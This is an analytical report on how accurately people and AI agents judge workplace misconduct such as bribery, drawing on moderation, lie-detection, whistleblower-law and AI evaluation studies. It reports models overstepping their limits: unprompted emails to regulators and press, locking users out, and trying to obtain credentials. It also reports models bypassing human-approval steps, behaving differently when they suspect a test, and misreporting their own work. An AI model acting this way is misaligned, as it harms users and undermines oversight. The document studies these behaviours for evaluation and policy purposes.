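Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the first Reddit study, the moderators agreed on 77% of comments and kappa was 0.46. Chance would therefore have produced about 57% agreement, and the moderators were a little under halfway from there to perfect agreement.

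Other studies found similar levels of agreement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found a kappa of 0.50 among people labelling hate speech. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), ten people judged each of 448 Arabic Facebook posts. Kappa was 0.37 when they went by personal opinion and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written rules. The written rules increased agreement, but even people from the same culture still disagreed a good deal. A developer that gives its agent a definition of bribery can expect a similar result.

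In *BAN-PL* (2023), trained moderators at the Polish site Wykop had slightly higher agreement, at 0.59. They were judging tweets without the context they normally have, so the figure may understate how well they agree at work. But moderators at work can be short of time. The hate-speech study cites an estimate that platform moderators review 600 to 800 items a day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. At Wykop, five moderators independently assess each flagged item and the majority decides. They find that 49% of what users report breaks no rule, so reports from Wykop's users are correct about as often as those from employees who call a hotline.

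Moderation logs can understate how much moderators disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators had disputed about one case in seven. Many of these disputes were people reversing automated removals. By one of the paper's counts, bots took part in 46% of the disputed actions, and by another, 87% of the disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. A case can count as disputed only if a second moderator acts on it, so the log shows no disagreement over cases that only one moderator reviewed.

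How much of this applies to fraud is uncertain. Whether a joke counts as harassment is partly a matter of values, whereas whether the honest broker had a contract is a matter of fact. But some misconduct judgments also depend partly on values, such as whether a "facilitation fee" is customary or corrupt. When researchers grade an AI's judgments in such cases against a single expert's opinion, even a second expert might score below 90% by the same measure.

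### Detecting lies

Many misconduct judgments depend on whether someone is telling the truth, and people are bad at judging that by watching. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time with no special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of honest statements for lies.

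Professional experience made almost no difference. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites the same analysis as finding that police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others with relevant experience did no better than novices; both groups scored between 53% and 55%. Experience may sometimes even reduce accuracy. In a police study, *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, officers from criminal investigation offices rated an innocent suspect as more likely to be guilty than less specialised officers did. The researchers hadn't set out to test this, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

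Experts do far better when they can ask questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) had an expert interview 33 people, some of whom had cheated, for *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*. He classified all 33 correctly. Students who watched the tapes got 79% right, which suggests that good questions draw out answers almost anyone can interpret. In a second experiment, which ScienceBlog describes, five US federal agents questioned people in their own way for 3 to 17 minutes and were right in 87 of 89 interviews.

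The perfect score is less remarkable than it looks because, according to The Psychologist, only four of the 33 people had cheated, and all four confessed before the interview ended. Someone who called everybody honest without interviewing them would have been right 88% of the time. The interviewer threatened an investigation if the cheating was meant to sabotage the study, and suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. Nobody confessed falsely, but with only 29 innocent people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rate of false confessions.

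For an agent, the difference between watching and questioning matters more than either score. An agent that infers from the tone of emails that a manager is lying is attempting a task that people get right 54% of the time, and matching them would be worthless. Experts do better largely because they can press the manager for details and check the answers. An agent that can only read a ledger lacks that advantage however well it reasons, but it might gain some of it if it were allowed to question people.

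### What the law requires of a human reporter

Whistleblower laws don't require a set accuracy rate, and mostly protect a person who had reasonable grounds for a report, even if the report proves wrong. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids public companies from punishing an employee for reporting "any conduct which the employee reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of the fraud and securities laws it lists. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe that the information on breaches reported was true" when they reported it.

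In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators who want to protect employees of AI companies, Ganz and Koch (2026) judge a belief's reasonableness by asking whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would have believed the same. Under this test, a bookkeeper who reports the exporter's eleven payments is protected even if the broker turns out to be licensed. A forensic accountant might not be, if someone with her training would have known about fast-track fees. Neither would be protected if she had the broker's contract on her desk and ignored it.

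Under the preamble to the EU directive, people who report inaccurate information by honest mistake should keep their protection. So should people who have reasonable suspicions but no positive evidence, though not those who pass on mere rumour. The directive also requires member states to penalise anyone who knowingly reports falsehoods. It protects honest reporters who are wrong so that people who hold only one piece of the evidence will still come forward.

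Lawmakers can ask for less than proof because a report only starts an inquiry. As Ganz and Koch note, the directive requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give the reporter substantive feedback within three months. In the meantime, someone with access to more records decides whether the accusation is true. Demanding proof at the outset would push employees into amateur investigations, which OpenAI, in its own staff policy, tells employees to avoid.

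Beri and Baker (2026) argue in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that companies' compliance with the law depends on how often false reports succeed, and that the number submitted matters little. If false accusations often led to fines, companies would expect punishment whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. If investigators throw the false reports out, companies keep that incentive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received awards that year. Because awards require large penalties and can take years, this doesn't mean that only 0.2% of tips were right, but it does show how much sifting a reporting system can involve.

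The argument leaves out the work of sifting tips. Beri and Baker themselves cite critics who say the commission has only 30 to 50 people to process its tips, or between 500 and 830 tips a year per person. It also leaves out the accused, who may spend months under suspicion before an investigator clears them.

Legal protection for honest mistakes also has a narrow scope. It stops employers from punishing people for disclosing information, but it doesn't permit anyone to freeze a company's accounts. An employee who did so on a reasonable but mistaken belief would need another defence. Even protection for disclosure depends on who receives the information. Ganz and Koch observe that international best practice protects going public where danger is urgent or wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, and that US law has no precedent for this. None of these statutes treats an AI agent as a reporter,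 so who would be responsible for its mistaken reports is a separate legal question.

### Retaliation as a check on careless reports

How much the fear of retaliation restrains human reporters depends partly on how common retaliation is. Beri and Baker measured this among 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. They wanted lessons for AI regulation, but the cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and employers unjustly dismissed between 20% and 30%. The ranges allow for cases where the record was unclear. Reporting damaged the careers of about half the whistleblowers, but helped the careers of at least 17%.

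The sample contains only people whose reports had an effect and became well known. Retaliation against someone who quietly tells the compliance officer about a padded expense claim may be much rarer. The sample does show that employers punish people who turn out to have been right, but because it leaves out reports that achieved nothing, it can't show whether fear of retaliation stops careless people from speaking up.

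The threshold formula shows what such a penalty does. Let C be the personal cost of reporting, in the same units as F and M, and suppose the reporter pays it whether or not the accusation is true. Reporting now has an expected cost of (1 − p)F + C, so the reporter should speak up only if

p > (F + C)/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 4, the threshold is 0.2 when reporting brings no personal harm. It rises to 0.4 when C = 1 and to 0.8 when C = 3. At C = 4 or more, nobody who gives full weight to the personal harm will report, even when certain. Retaliation therefore raises the threshold unevenly, silencing a junior employee with strong evidence while leaving an executive close to retirement able to report on a hunch.

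If this check mattered a great deal, people who give their names should be more accurate than people who don't, and they are. At the median organisation in the NAVEX data, investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. But the gap may also arise because investigators can go back to named reporters with questions, whereas only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. The medians for different reporting channels don't fit a simple explanation based on fear either.

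| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Other, generally in person | 3% | 60% |

Reports made in person are the least often anonymous and the most accurate, as the theory predicts. But web reports are substantiated more often than hotline calls, even though more of them are anonymous. Filling in a form may prompt people to give details they leave out on the telephone.

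For an agent, C is close to zero, but a developer who thinks human caution is worth copying can raise the agent's threshold, for example from 0.2 to 0.4. It is less clear whether the developer should, because whistleblower laws exist to lower C for people. Ganz and Koch would have the law presume that any dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, and would make individual managers criminally liable for it. If legislators think the accuracy gained through fear doesn't justify the reports it prevents, it is odd to require a substitute for that fear in machines.

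The best answer to this is that legislators can remove the penalty for people because people report rarely even when it is safe. The median organisation in the NAVEX data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in a year. Reporting takes time and is unpleasant, and most employees see only a small part of the business. An agent that reads every ledger has none of these limits, so removing its last restraint could have a much larger effect.

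### Is parity too weak, or perfection too much to ask?

These records support two opposite arguments. The first is that matching human accuracy is too weak a test for an AI, because human reporters are wrong more often than they are right, and an AI no better than them will accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. The second is that it is unfair to require an AI to be right nine times in ten when nobody requires that of a human whistleblower.

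The first argument is sound for actions that take effect before anyone checks them. A 44% chance of being right does not justify freezing an exporter's payments. But 44% is how often employees are right when they report a suspicion to an investigator, and no sensible person would let them freeze accounts on a suspicion alone. For a freeze, matching human experts means being as accurate as an examiner who has completed an inquiry. That standard is demanding, even if the fraud survey's 97% figure considerably overstates examiners' accuracy.

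For internal flags, matching human accuracy can be harder than a 44% target sounds. Misconduct is rare in ordinary office tasks, so for 44% of its reports to be right, the observer watching those tasks could misjudge only about 1 innocent task in 8,700, instead of 1 in 100. Human reporters may reach 44% largely because they report so little of what they see.

The second argument is right that an AI shouldn't have to be nearly perfect before it can flag misconduct internally. Companies already run reporting systems in which more than half of the accusations are not substantiated, and laws protect the people who make them. The typical fraud in the ACFE survey lasted a year. If an agent could have flagged some of those frauds in the second month with 60% accuracy, requiring 99% would have let the thefts continue and protected few innocent people, since a compliance officer would have checked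 each flag.

But the people with a claim to fairness are the honest broker and anyone the bribes cheat, not the agent. The law is lenient towards mistaken reporters partly for their own sake, because they took a risk, and partly because they would stay silent without protection. An agent doesn't need that encouragement, since its developer can instruct it to report. The law is also lenient because someone will check the report before acting on it. That reason applies to an agent as fully as to an employee, provided there are enough people to do the checking.

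## Controlled tests: how well AI systems judge misconduct

The records of human reporters can't show how well an AI would do the same job, so developers and researchers test models in fictional workplaces. The best-known of these tests measure whether a model will report wrongdoing it comes across. The expert-human standard depends on how often the model is right about who is guilty, and a model can readily report wrongdoing but judge guilt poorly, or the reverse.

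### What Anthropic's system cards show

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how the developer tested the model. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a blog post for compliance officers, recounts one of the card's scenarios, in which Claude managed information for a fictional pharmaceutical company. The testers gave Claude an email tool and instructed it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with routine procedures. They then gave it data suggesting fraud in the safety results of a clinical trial. Claude summarised the evidence and emailed it to the US Food and Drug Administration, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. In other scenarios, where Claude encountered egregious wrongdoing, had access to a command line and was told to take initiative,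 it sometimes locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police. The testers had given it more freedom to act than the standard product allows.

Radical Compliance raises the question of why Claude didn't try the company's internal hotline first. The testers may never have given it one, in which case the email reveals little about how Claude chooses between channels. Or Claude may have decided that it couldn't trust the management. That would be another judgment it could get wrong, about people it had never met.

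The scenario tests only whether a model is willing to report fraud, because the testers wrote the fraud into it. A model that accused every drug company whose trial data it read would have sent the same email. To distinguish that model from one with good judgment, the testers would have needed a second company whose data looked equally alarming but had an innocent explanation, such as a database error that staff had already found and corrected.

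A later card, for Claude Opus 4.7, bears a little more directly on false reports. In the passage that *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes, Anthropic reports that whistleblowing arose only in scenarios that placed the model inside an organisation deliberately concealing serious harm. How reassuring that is depends on how many innocent organisations in the tests looked guilty. If a model makes no false reports in n independent innocent cases, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-report rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred such cases would put the rate below about 1%. An observer of ordinary office tasks needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000 before 90% of its reports are right, and showing that would take about 300,000 innocent cases without a false report.

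Anthropic called the whistleblowing unintended but continued to advise against giving these models powerful tools in settings where they would see information that "a reasonable person could read as evidence of high-stakes institutional wrongdoing". That wording covers both the honest broker and the corrupt one. Letting an agent read the exporter's ledger and freeze its payments comes close to what Anthropic advises against.

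By September 2026 the testing was much broader. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, for the card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model with different safeguards. In each session an investigator model writes the instructions, plays the users and invents tools and their results, though some sessions use real tools on isolated computers. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen measures. One measure is whistleblowing, defined as "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing", for which a lower score is better.

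A model that never reported anyone would therefore get the best possible score. If the score falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be accusing fewer innocent people, or it may be ignoring more guilty ones. Anthropic also averages the score over all sessions, including those with nothing to report, and cautions that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Its commentary on this group of measures is mainly about other behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to get around steps that needed human approval, and slightly less inclined to probe the limits of its permissions.

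In the same audit, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This could lead to missed reports, because a corrupt manager who tells such an agent that the legal department has approved the consultancy's fees is more likely to be believed. But the honest manager would truthfully say the same thing, and an agent that believed neither would be no better at telling them apart.

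The models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the November card for Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity during the audit. A judge model classified Mythos 5.2 as treating the situation as a test, and letting this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. A model that spots a staged fraud might not report it, even though it would report the same fraud at a real company, or it might report it because it thinks nobody will be hurt.

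### Tests that include the innocent

One partial remedy is to run the same scenario twice and change only the part that makes it wrong. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) uses this design. An assistant doing an ordinary task, such as handling a reservation or an invoice, finds a hidden message that it did not help write and was not asked to look for. In the harmless version, the message is an instruction to keep the booking, and in the harmful version, it is an instruction to cancel the booking without permission. If the assistant reports both equally often, it is reacting to the concealment rather than the harm.

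A hidden instruction to preserve a booking is still an easy case, because only the hiding looks like misconduct. A benign case that closely resembles misconduct would be a hidden instruction to cancel a booking, with the customer's request for the cancellation in another file.

Anthropic has used a similar method to test Claude models for favouritism. It asked them to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as unauthorised actions, and told them that either another copy of Claude or a different company's model had produced each one. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when it believed the transcript came from Claude, but only by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. Because every transcript contained bad behaviour, the test couldn't detect whether the models judged acceptable behaviour too harshly.

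AI systems already judge misconduct in bulk in one setting, the training of other AI systems. Anthropic runs an automated classifier over training episodes to find cases where a model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. On a set of tasks shared by several models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, but if it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 honest episodes, more than half of its flags would be mistaken. The 0.18% is only the rate of flags, and measuring accuracy would require someone to check a sample of flagged and unflagged episodes by hand. The classifier's task is also much easier than judging the exporter, because it can compare what the model wrote with a record of what the model did.

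None of these results compares a current model's rates of both false and missed reports with those of human experts judging the same cases. Testing a model against the expert-human standard requires that comparison.

The researchers would begin with closed investigations in which later evidence, such as bank records or the port's own receipts, had settled what happened. They would then not have to treat a panel's opinion as the correct answer. *AIs as Whistleblowers* asks whether anyone can define a reasonable ground truth for "appropriate whistleblowing". That may be difficult, because people disagree about when a report is worth making. But whether the exporter paid bribes is a question of fact, so the researchers could check an AI's judgment against the evidence.

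For each guilty exporter, the researchers would find a lawful one whose ledger looked almost the same. Forensic accountants and AI agents from several developers would then review the same files, with instructions to reconcile the accounts and not to hunt for bribes. They would first see only the ledger, estimate the probability of bribery and choose whether to do nothing, ask about the payments, flag them internally, report them externally or freeze them. They could then request documents and question the people involved before judging again. The first round would compare skill at reading evidence, and the second would show how much the accountants gain from being able to investigate. The researchers would count errors separately for each action.

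Such a study would have to be fairly large. In the invented example of 100 exporters, the accountant wrongly reported 8 of the 80 lawful firms (10%) and the sharp agent 4 (5%), but that difference could easily be due to luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, the study would need each reviewer to judge roughly 430 lawful cases. Lawful cases may be the hardest to collect, because companies have little reason to publish the files of investigations that found no wrongdoing.

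### Similar verdicts, different motives

Answer keys are hard to get, so one alternative is to test whether a model agrees with people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, show that such a test can miss differences in the motives that models and people attribute to someone. They used a story from an earlier German study. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated Dr Bauer's moral character and motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher had five language models give the same ratings, 200 times for each version of the story, while playing respondents whose ages, genders and student status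 roughly matched the human samples.

The models and the people judged Dr Bauer's character similarly. Across the four endings, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller human group and at 0.75 to 0.94 with those of the larger. Most of the models, like the people, rated Dr Bauer's character higher when Dr Bauer spoke up. They agreed less with the people about Dr Bauer's motives. This table shows how the average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, with the smaller human group for comparison.

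| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

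People didn't think Dr Bauer cared any more about others when reporting than when keeping quiet, and they suspected more of a wish to harm Dr Schmitt. All five models attributed more concern for others to Dr Bauer when reporting, and three attributed less hostility. People also thought worse of Dr Bauer's character when they suspected hostility, but this link was weaker in four of the models.

These are old models, but newer ones show the same pattern. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported, all four models gave higher ratings for concern for others, and lower ratings for self-interest and hostility, than people did.

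Wu and Shi used Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose internal activity researchers can inspect, to test whether models detect possible malice but have learned not to report it. They trained a simple detector for each motive on short texts that stated why someone had acted, then applied it just before the model gave its rating. They put the detector's reading and the rating on one scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department, the reading for hostility was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference well within the margin of error. For concern for others, the reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. Gemma had detected almost no malice, so it wasn't leaving any out of its rating, but it rated Dr Bauer's concern for others far higher than its internal activity indicated.

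Gemma could identify malice when the story gave a reason for it. In a related story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people, depending on the ending, wrote that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of Gemma's answers said this.

The two studies show that a model can reach the same verdict as people without weighing the same considerations. They don't test whether models can detect fraud, because the stories present it as a fact. Nor do they show that the models are wrong about motives, since Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive to compare with the ratings. Still, the difference could matter when a case depends on a consideration the model doesn't weigh. Suppose a rival consultancy sends the exporter's agent a tip that the broker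 is paying bribes. An experienced compliance officer might wonder what the rival stands to gain. If Gemma's tendency carries over to such work, an agent might not consider this unless something in the files suggested it. A test made up of honest tips would not reveal this difference, because the agent and the officer would agree until they saw the planted tip.

The difference could also mean that the agent judges more accurately. Spiteful people sometimes report real frauds, and a reviewer who dismisses reports because of the accuser's motives will miss some of those frauds. Finding out whether suspicion of the accuser improves accuracy requires cases with known outcomes.

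A high correlation with human ratings can be misleading even about verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those of the smaller human group, yet it rated Dr Bauer's character at 4.09 for staying silent and 4.08 for going to the newspaper. An agent that made this mistake at work would treat covering up a fraud and exposing it in the press as morally equivalent.

### Missing organisational context

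An agent may not know general facts that bear on the exporter's payments, for example that ports publish fast-track fees and that licensed brokers charge commission on them. Better models will know more of these facts and can look up many of the rest. The agent may also not know facts specific to this case, such as the broker's contract.

Even a more intelligent agent can't know what is in a file it isn't allowed to open. Suppose 100 exporters have identical ledgers, and 20 of them are paying bribes. The best possible reader of those ledgers would put the probability of bribery at 0.2 for each exporter. It could report all 100 or none, but it couldn't pick out the guilty 20. A better model would at least be more likely to realise that the ledgers only justify an estimate of 0.2, while a weaker one might wrongly estimate 0.9.

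Companies can ease this limit by giving agents wider access, and in some workplaces agents already have a lot. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that AI research agents can read file systems and staff messages, which may be more than any single employee sees. Wider access reduces staff privacy, and an agent that reads more also comes across more innocent activity that looks like misconduct.

### Little chance to investigate

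Much of a human expert's advantage in spotting lies comes from asking questions, while an AI agent may have only a ledger and a deadline. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that investigating delays the user's task and uses up its computing budget. The post proposes that an AI weigh the delay and the computing use against how likely and how serious the misconduct is.

Better models should get more from the same opportunities to investigate, by choosing more revealing documents or asking questions that a guilty manager would struggle to answer. But they can't give themselves permission to ask. A company could let the agent contact brokers or request files through the compliance officer, and even a modest model might then judge better than a much more capable one that has only the ledger.

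Simply encouraging agents to find things out carries some risk. When Anthropic gave Claude models computer tasks that began at a login screen and provided no password, all of them tried to get credentials every time. Anthropic traced the habit to training tasks that had rewarded it, and has since removed tasks with such flaws from future training until it can improve them. The models were trying to complete their work, not to expose anyone. But an agent that needs the broker's contract to settle a suspicion has a similar reason to bypass access controls, and might commit a security breach by doing so.

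### Confidence that may not match accuracy

Stronger models can still judge their own conclusions poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 card on an exercise in which teams used the model for biological research. The model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated" about how novel ideas were and which technical details mattered. Judging misconduct also depends largely on deciding which details matter, although performance in biology may not carry over to accounts.

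A test of factual recall shows that a model can answer more often without becoming more accurate. The model may decline to answer, and its score is the share of answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, 0.57, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Because a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, answering improves the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If an agent should flag misconduct internally at 20% confidence and call the police only at 90%, using 50% for both would make it flag too rarely and call the police much too readily.

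Convenience can also distort a model's confidence. Anthropic's audit measures "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches a conclusion because it suits the task, and would have reached a different one if the task were different. Mythos 5.1 did this less than Mythos 5 and about as much as Opus 5. It is convenient for an agent that has to reconcile the accounts to conclude that the payments are lawful, and for an agent told to look for fraud to conclude that they are bribes.

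Better models and training could do more to remove this limit than the other two, since a developer can correct a model's confidence once it knows how often the model is right at each level. In misconduct cases, though, the developer may never find out how often the model is right. Suppose an agent puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 in 100 cases and investigators substantiate 60. Some of the people in the other 40 cases will be innocent, and some are probably guilty but left no records. If the developer trains the model to match the investigators' findings, the model will learn to predict what investigators can prove. That is a safer basis for an accusation, but the model will overlook the kinds of misconduct that investigators usually miss.

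## Experiments on how people judge errors by machines and by humans

A compliance officer who receives an AI agent's reports rarely knows its error rate, but she sees some of its mistakes, and they affect how seriously she takes its next report. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same mistake, or to avoid it after seeing it err. If people react this way to AI agents, an agent's false report damages trust more than an accountant's does, which might be a reason to hold the agent to a higher standard.

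### Losing confidence after a mistake

The best-known experiments are the five that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school's admissions officer. They saw the application data of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

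The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They would earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

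In the group that saw both sets of forecasts, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This happened in all four experiments that varied what people saw, including two about airline traffic in which the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but the group that saw both was still among the least likely to bet on it.

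People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of 0.55. People's average confidence in themselves was 2.70 if they had seen no forecasts and 2.47 if they had seen only their own, a difference of 0.23 that was not statistically significant.

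Some of this may be leniency towards oneself rather than towards humans in general. In another experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had made forecasts earlier. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model by 0.44, and seeing the stranger's lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32. People who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it, but the gap in confidence was much smaller. A compliance officer comparing an AI agent with an accountant is in a similar position, because she isn't judging her own work.

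Unrealistic expectations may also contribute. In the larger airline experiment, the task was to rank the 50 US states by number of departing passengers. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 states exactly right, but it placed six. They expected to place 17 themselves, but humans placed about two.

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, found that people reacted more harshly to algorithms that err than to humans who do.

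### What people regard as normal

In most such experiments, the algorithm takes over a job that people think of as human work. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether this explains why people judge algorithms' errors more harshly. They had 594 people read about a fictional college. Some read that human admissions officers were the conventional choice. The officers had done the job for ten years, 85% of the field used them, and the college depended on them. Others read the same about an algorithm.

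Participants then learned that either an officer or an algorithm had reviewed 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who went on to fail. The reviewer was supposed to pick out those 30 but missed 16. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 6, how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continuing to use the reviewer, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants also recommended using either humans or algorithms in future. In a second experiment, 605 other people read about an analyst or an algorithm that missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

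| | Severity, algorithm erred | Severity, human erred | Still recommended the erring algorithm | Still recommended the erring human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans conventional | 5.01 | 4.23 | 11% | 55% |
| Admissions, algorithms conventional | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19% | 18% |
| Loudspeakers, humans conventional | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6% | 48% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithms conventional | 5.16 | 4.93 | 31% | 7% |

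When algorithms were conventional, the gap in severity ratings shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.68 to 0.23 for loudspeakers. In the admissions experiment, this was mostly because people judged the human more harshly (by 0.37); they judged the algorithm only slightly more leniently (by 0.10). Recommendations changed far more than severity ratings did. For loudspeakers, the preference reversed, and people were about four times as likely to stand by an erring algorithm as by an erring human.

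The preference for the conventional choice may be partly sensible. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants could assume a method most of the field has used for ten years works fairly well and would be costly to replace. Participants also answered questions about invented cases, with nothing at stake.

The reviewers' mistakes in both experiments were failures to detect something, so they resemble missed reports. Neither experiment tested how people judge a reviewer who wrongly predicts that a good student will fail, which would be closer to a false report.

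### Evidence that people trust algorithms

People can also prefer algorithms to humans. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and had a chance to revise their guess. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. On average, the first group moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice, and the second group moved theirs 30%. The effect also appeared in several other tasks, including predicting whom a stranger would find attractive.

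These participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. People may trust algorithms more than humans at first and lose that trust when they see errors.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. It also didn't extend to national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Compliance officers are professionals too, so they may be less willing than the general public to rely on an agent's reports.

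People discount advice from humans as well as from machines, so ignoring good advice from an AI isn't proof of a bias against machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, about 45% of each sample rejected correct advice from an AI system, which was more common than accepting wrong advice. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would usually have made them more accurate.

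Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that bias against AI is small on average but varies a great deal. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from about 119,000 people. On average, people accepted AI 0.15 standard deviations less than a human doing the same task. At that difference, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 54% of the time. Individual results ranged from 2.04 standard deviations against AI to 1.53 in its favour.

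Acceptance also rose by about 0.02 standard deviations with each year of publication. If that continued and nothing else changed, the average bias would disappear in seven or eight years. Acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower when the AI acted itself than when it only gave advice, and 0.20 lower for tasks that involved moral judgment. An agent that freezes a company's payments because it suspects bribery is both acting itself and making a moral judgment. An internal flag is closer to advice, so people might accept it more readily.

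*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for individual treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. Someone accused of bribery would presumably want her accuser to consider her particular circumstances, which suggests she would prefer a human.

Sometimes no bias appears. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, told people that answers to economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, and asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. Participants didn't systematically favour the economists.

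### The kind of mistake

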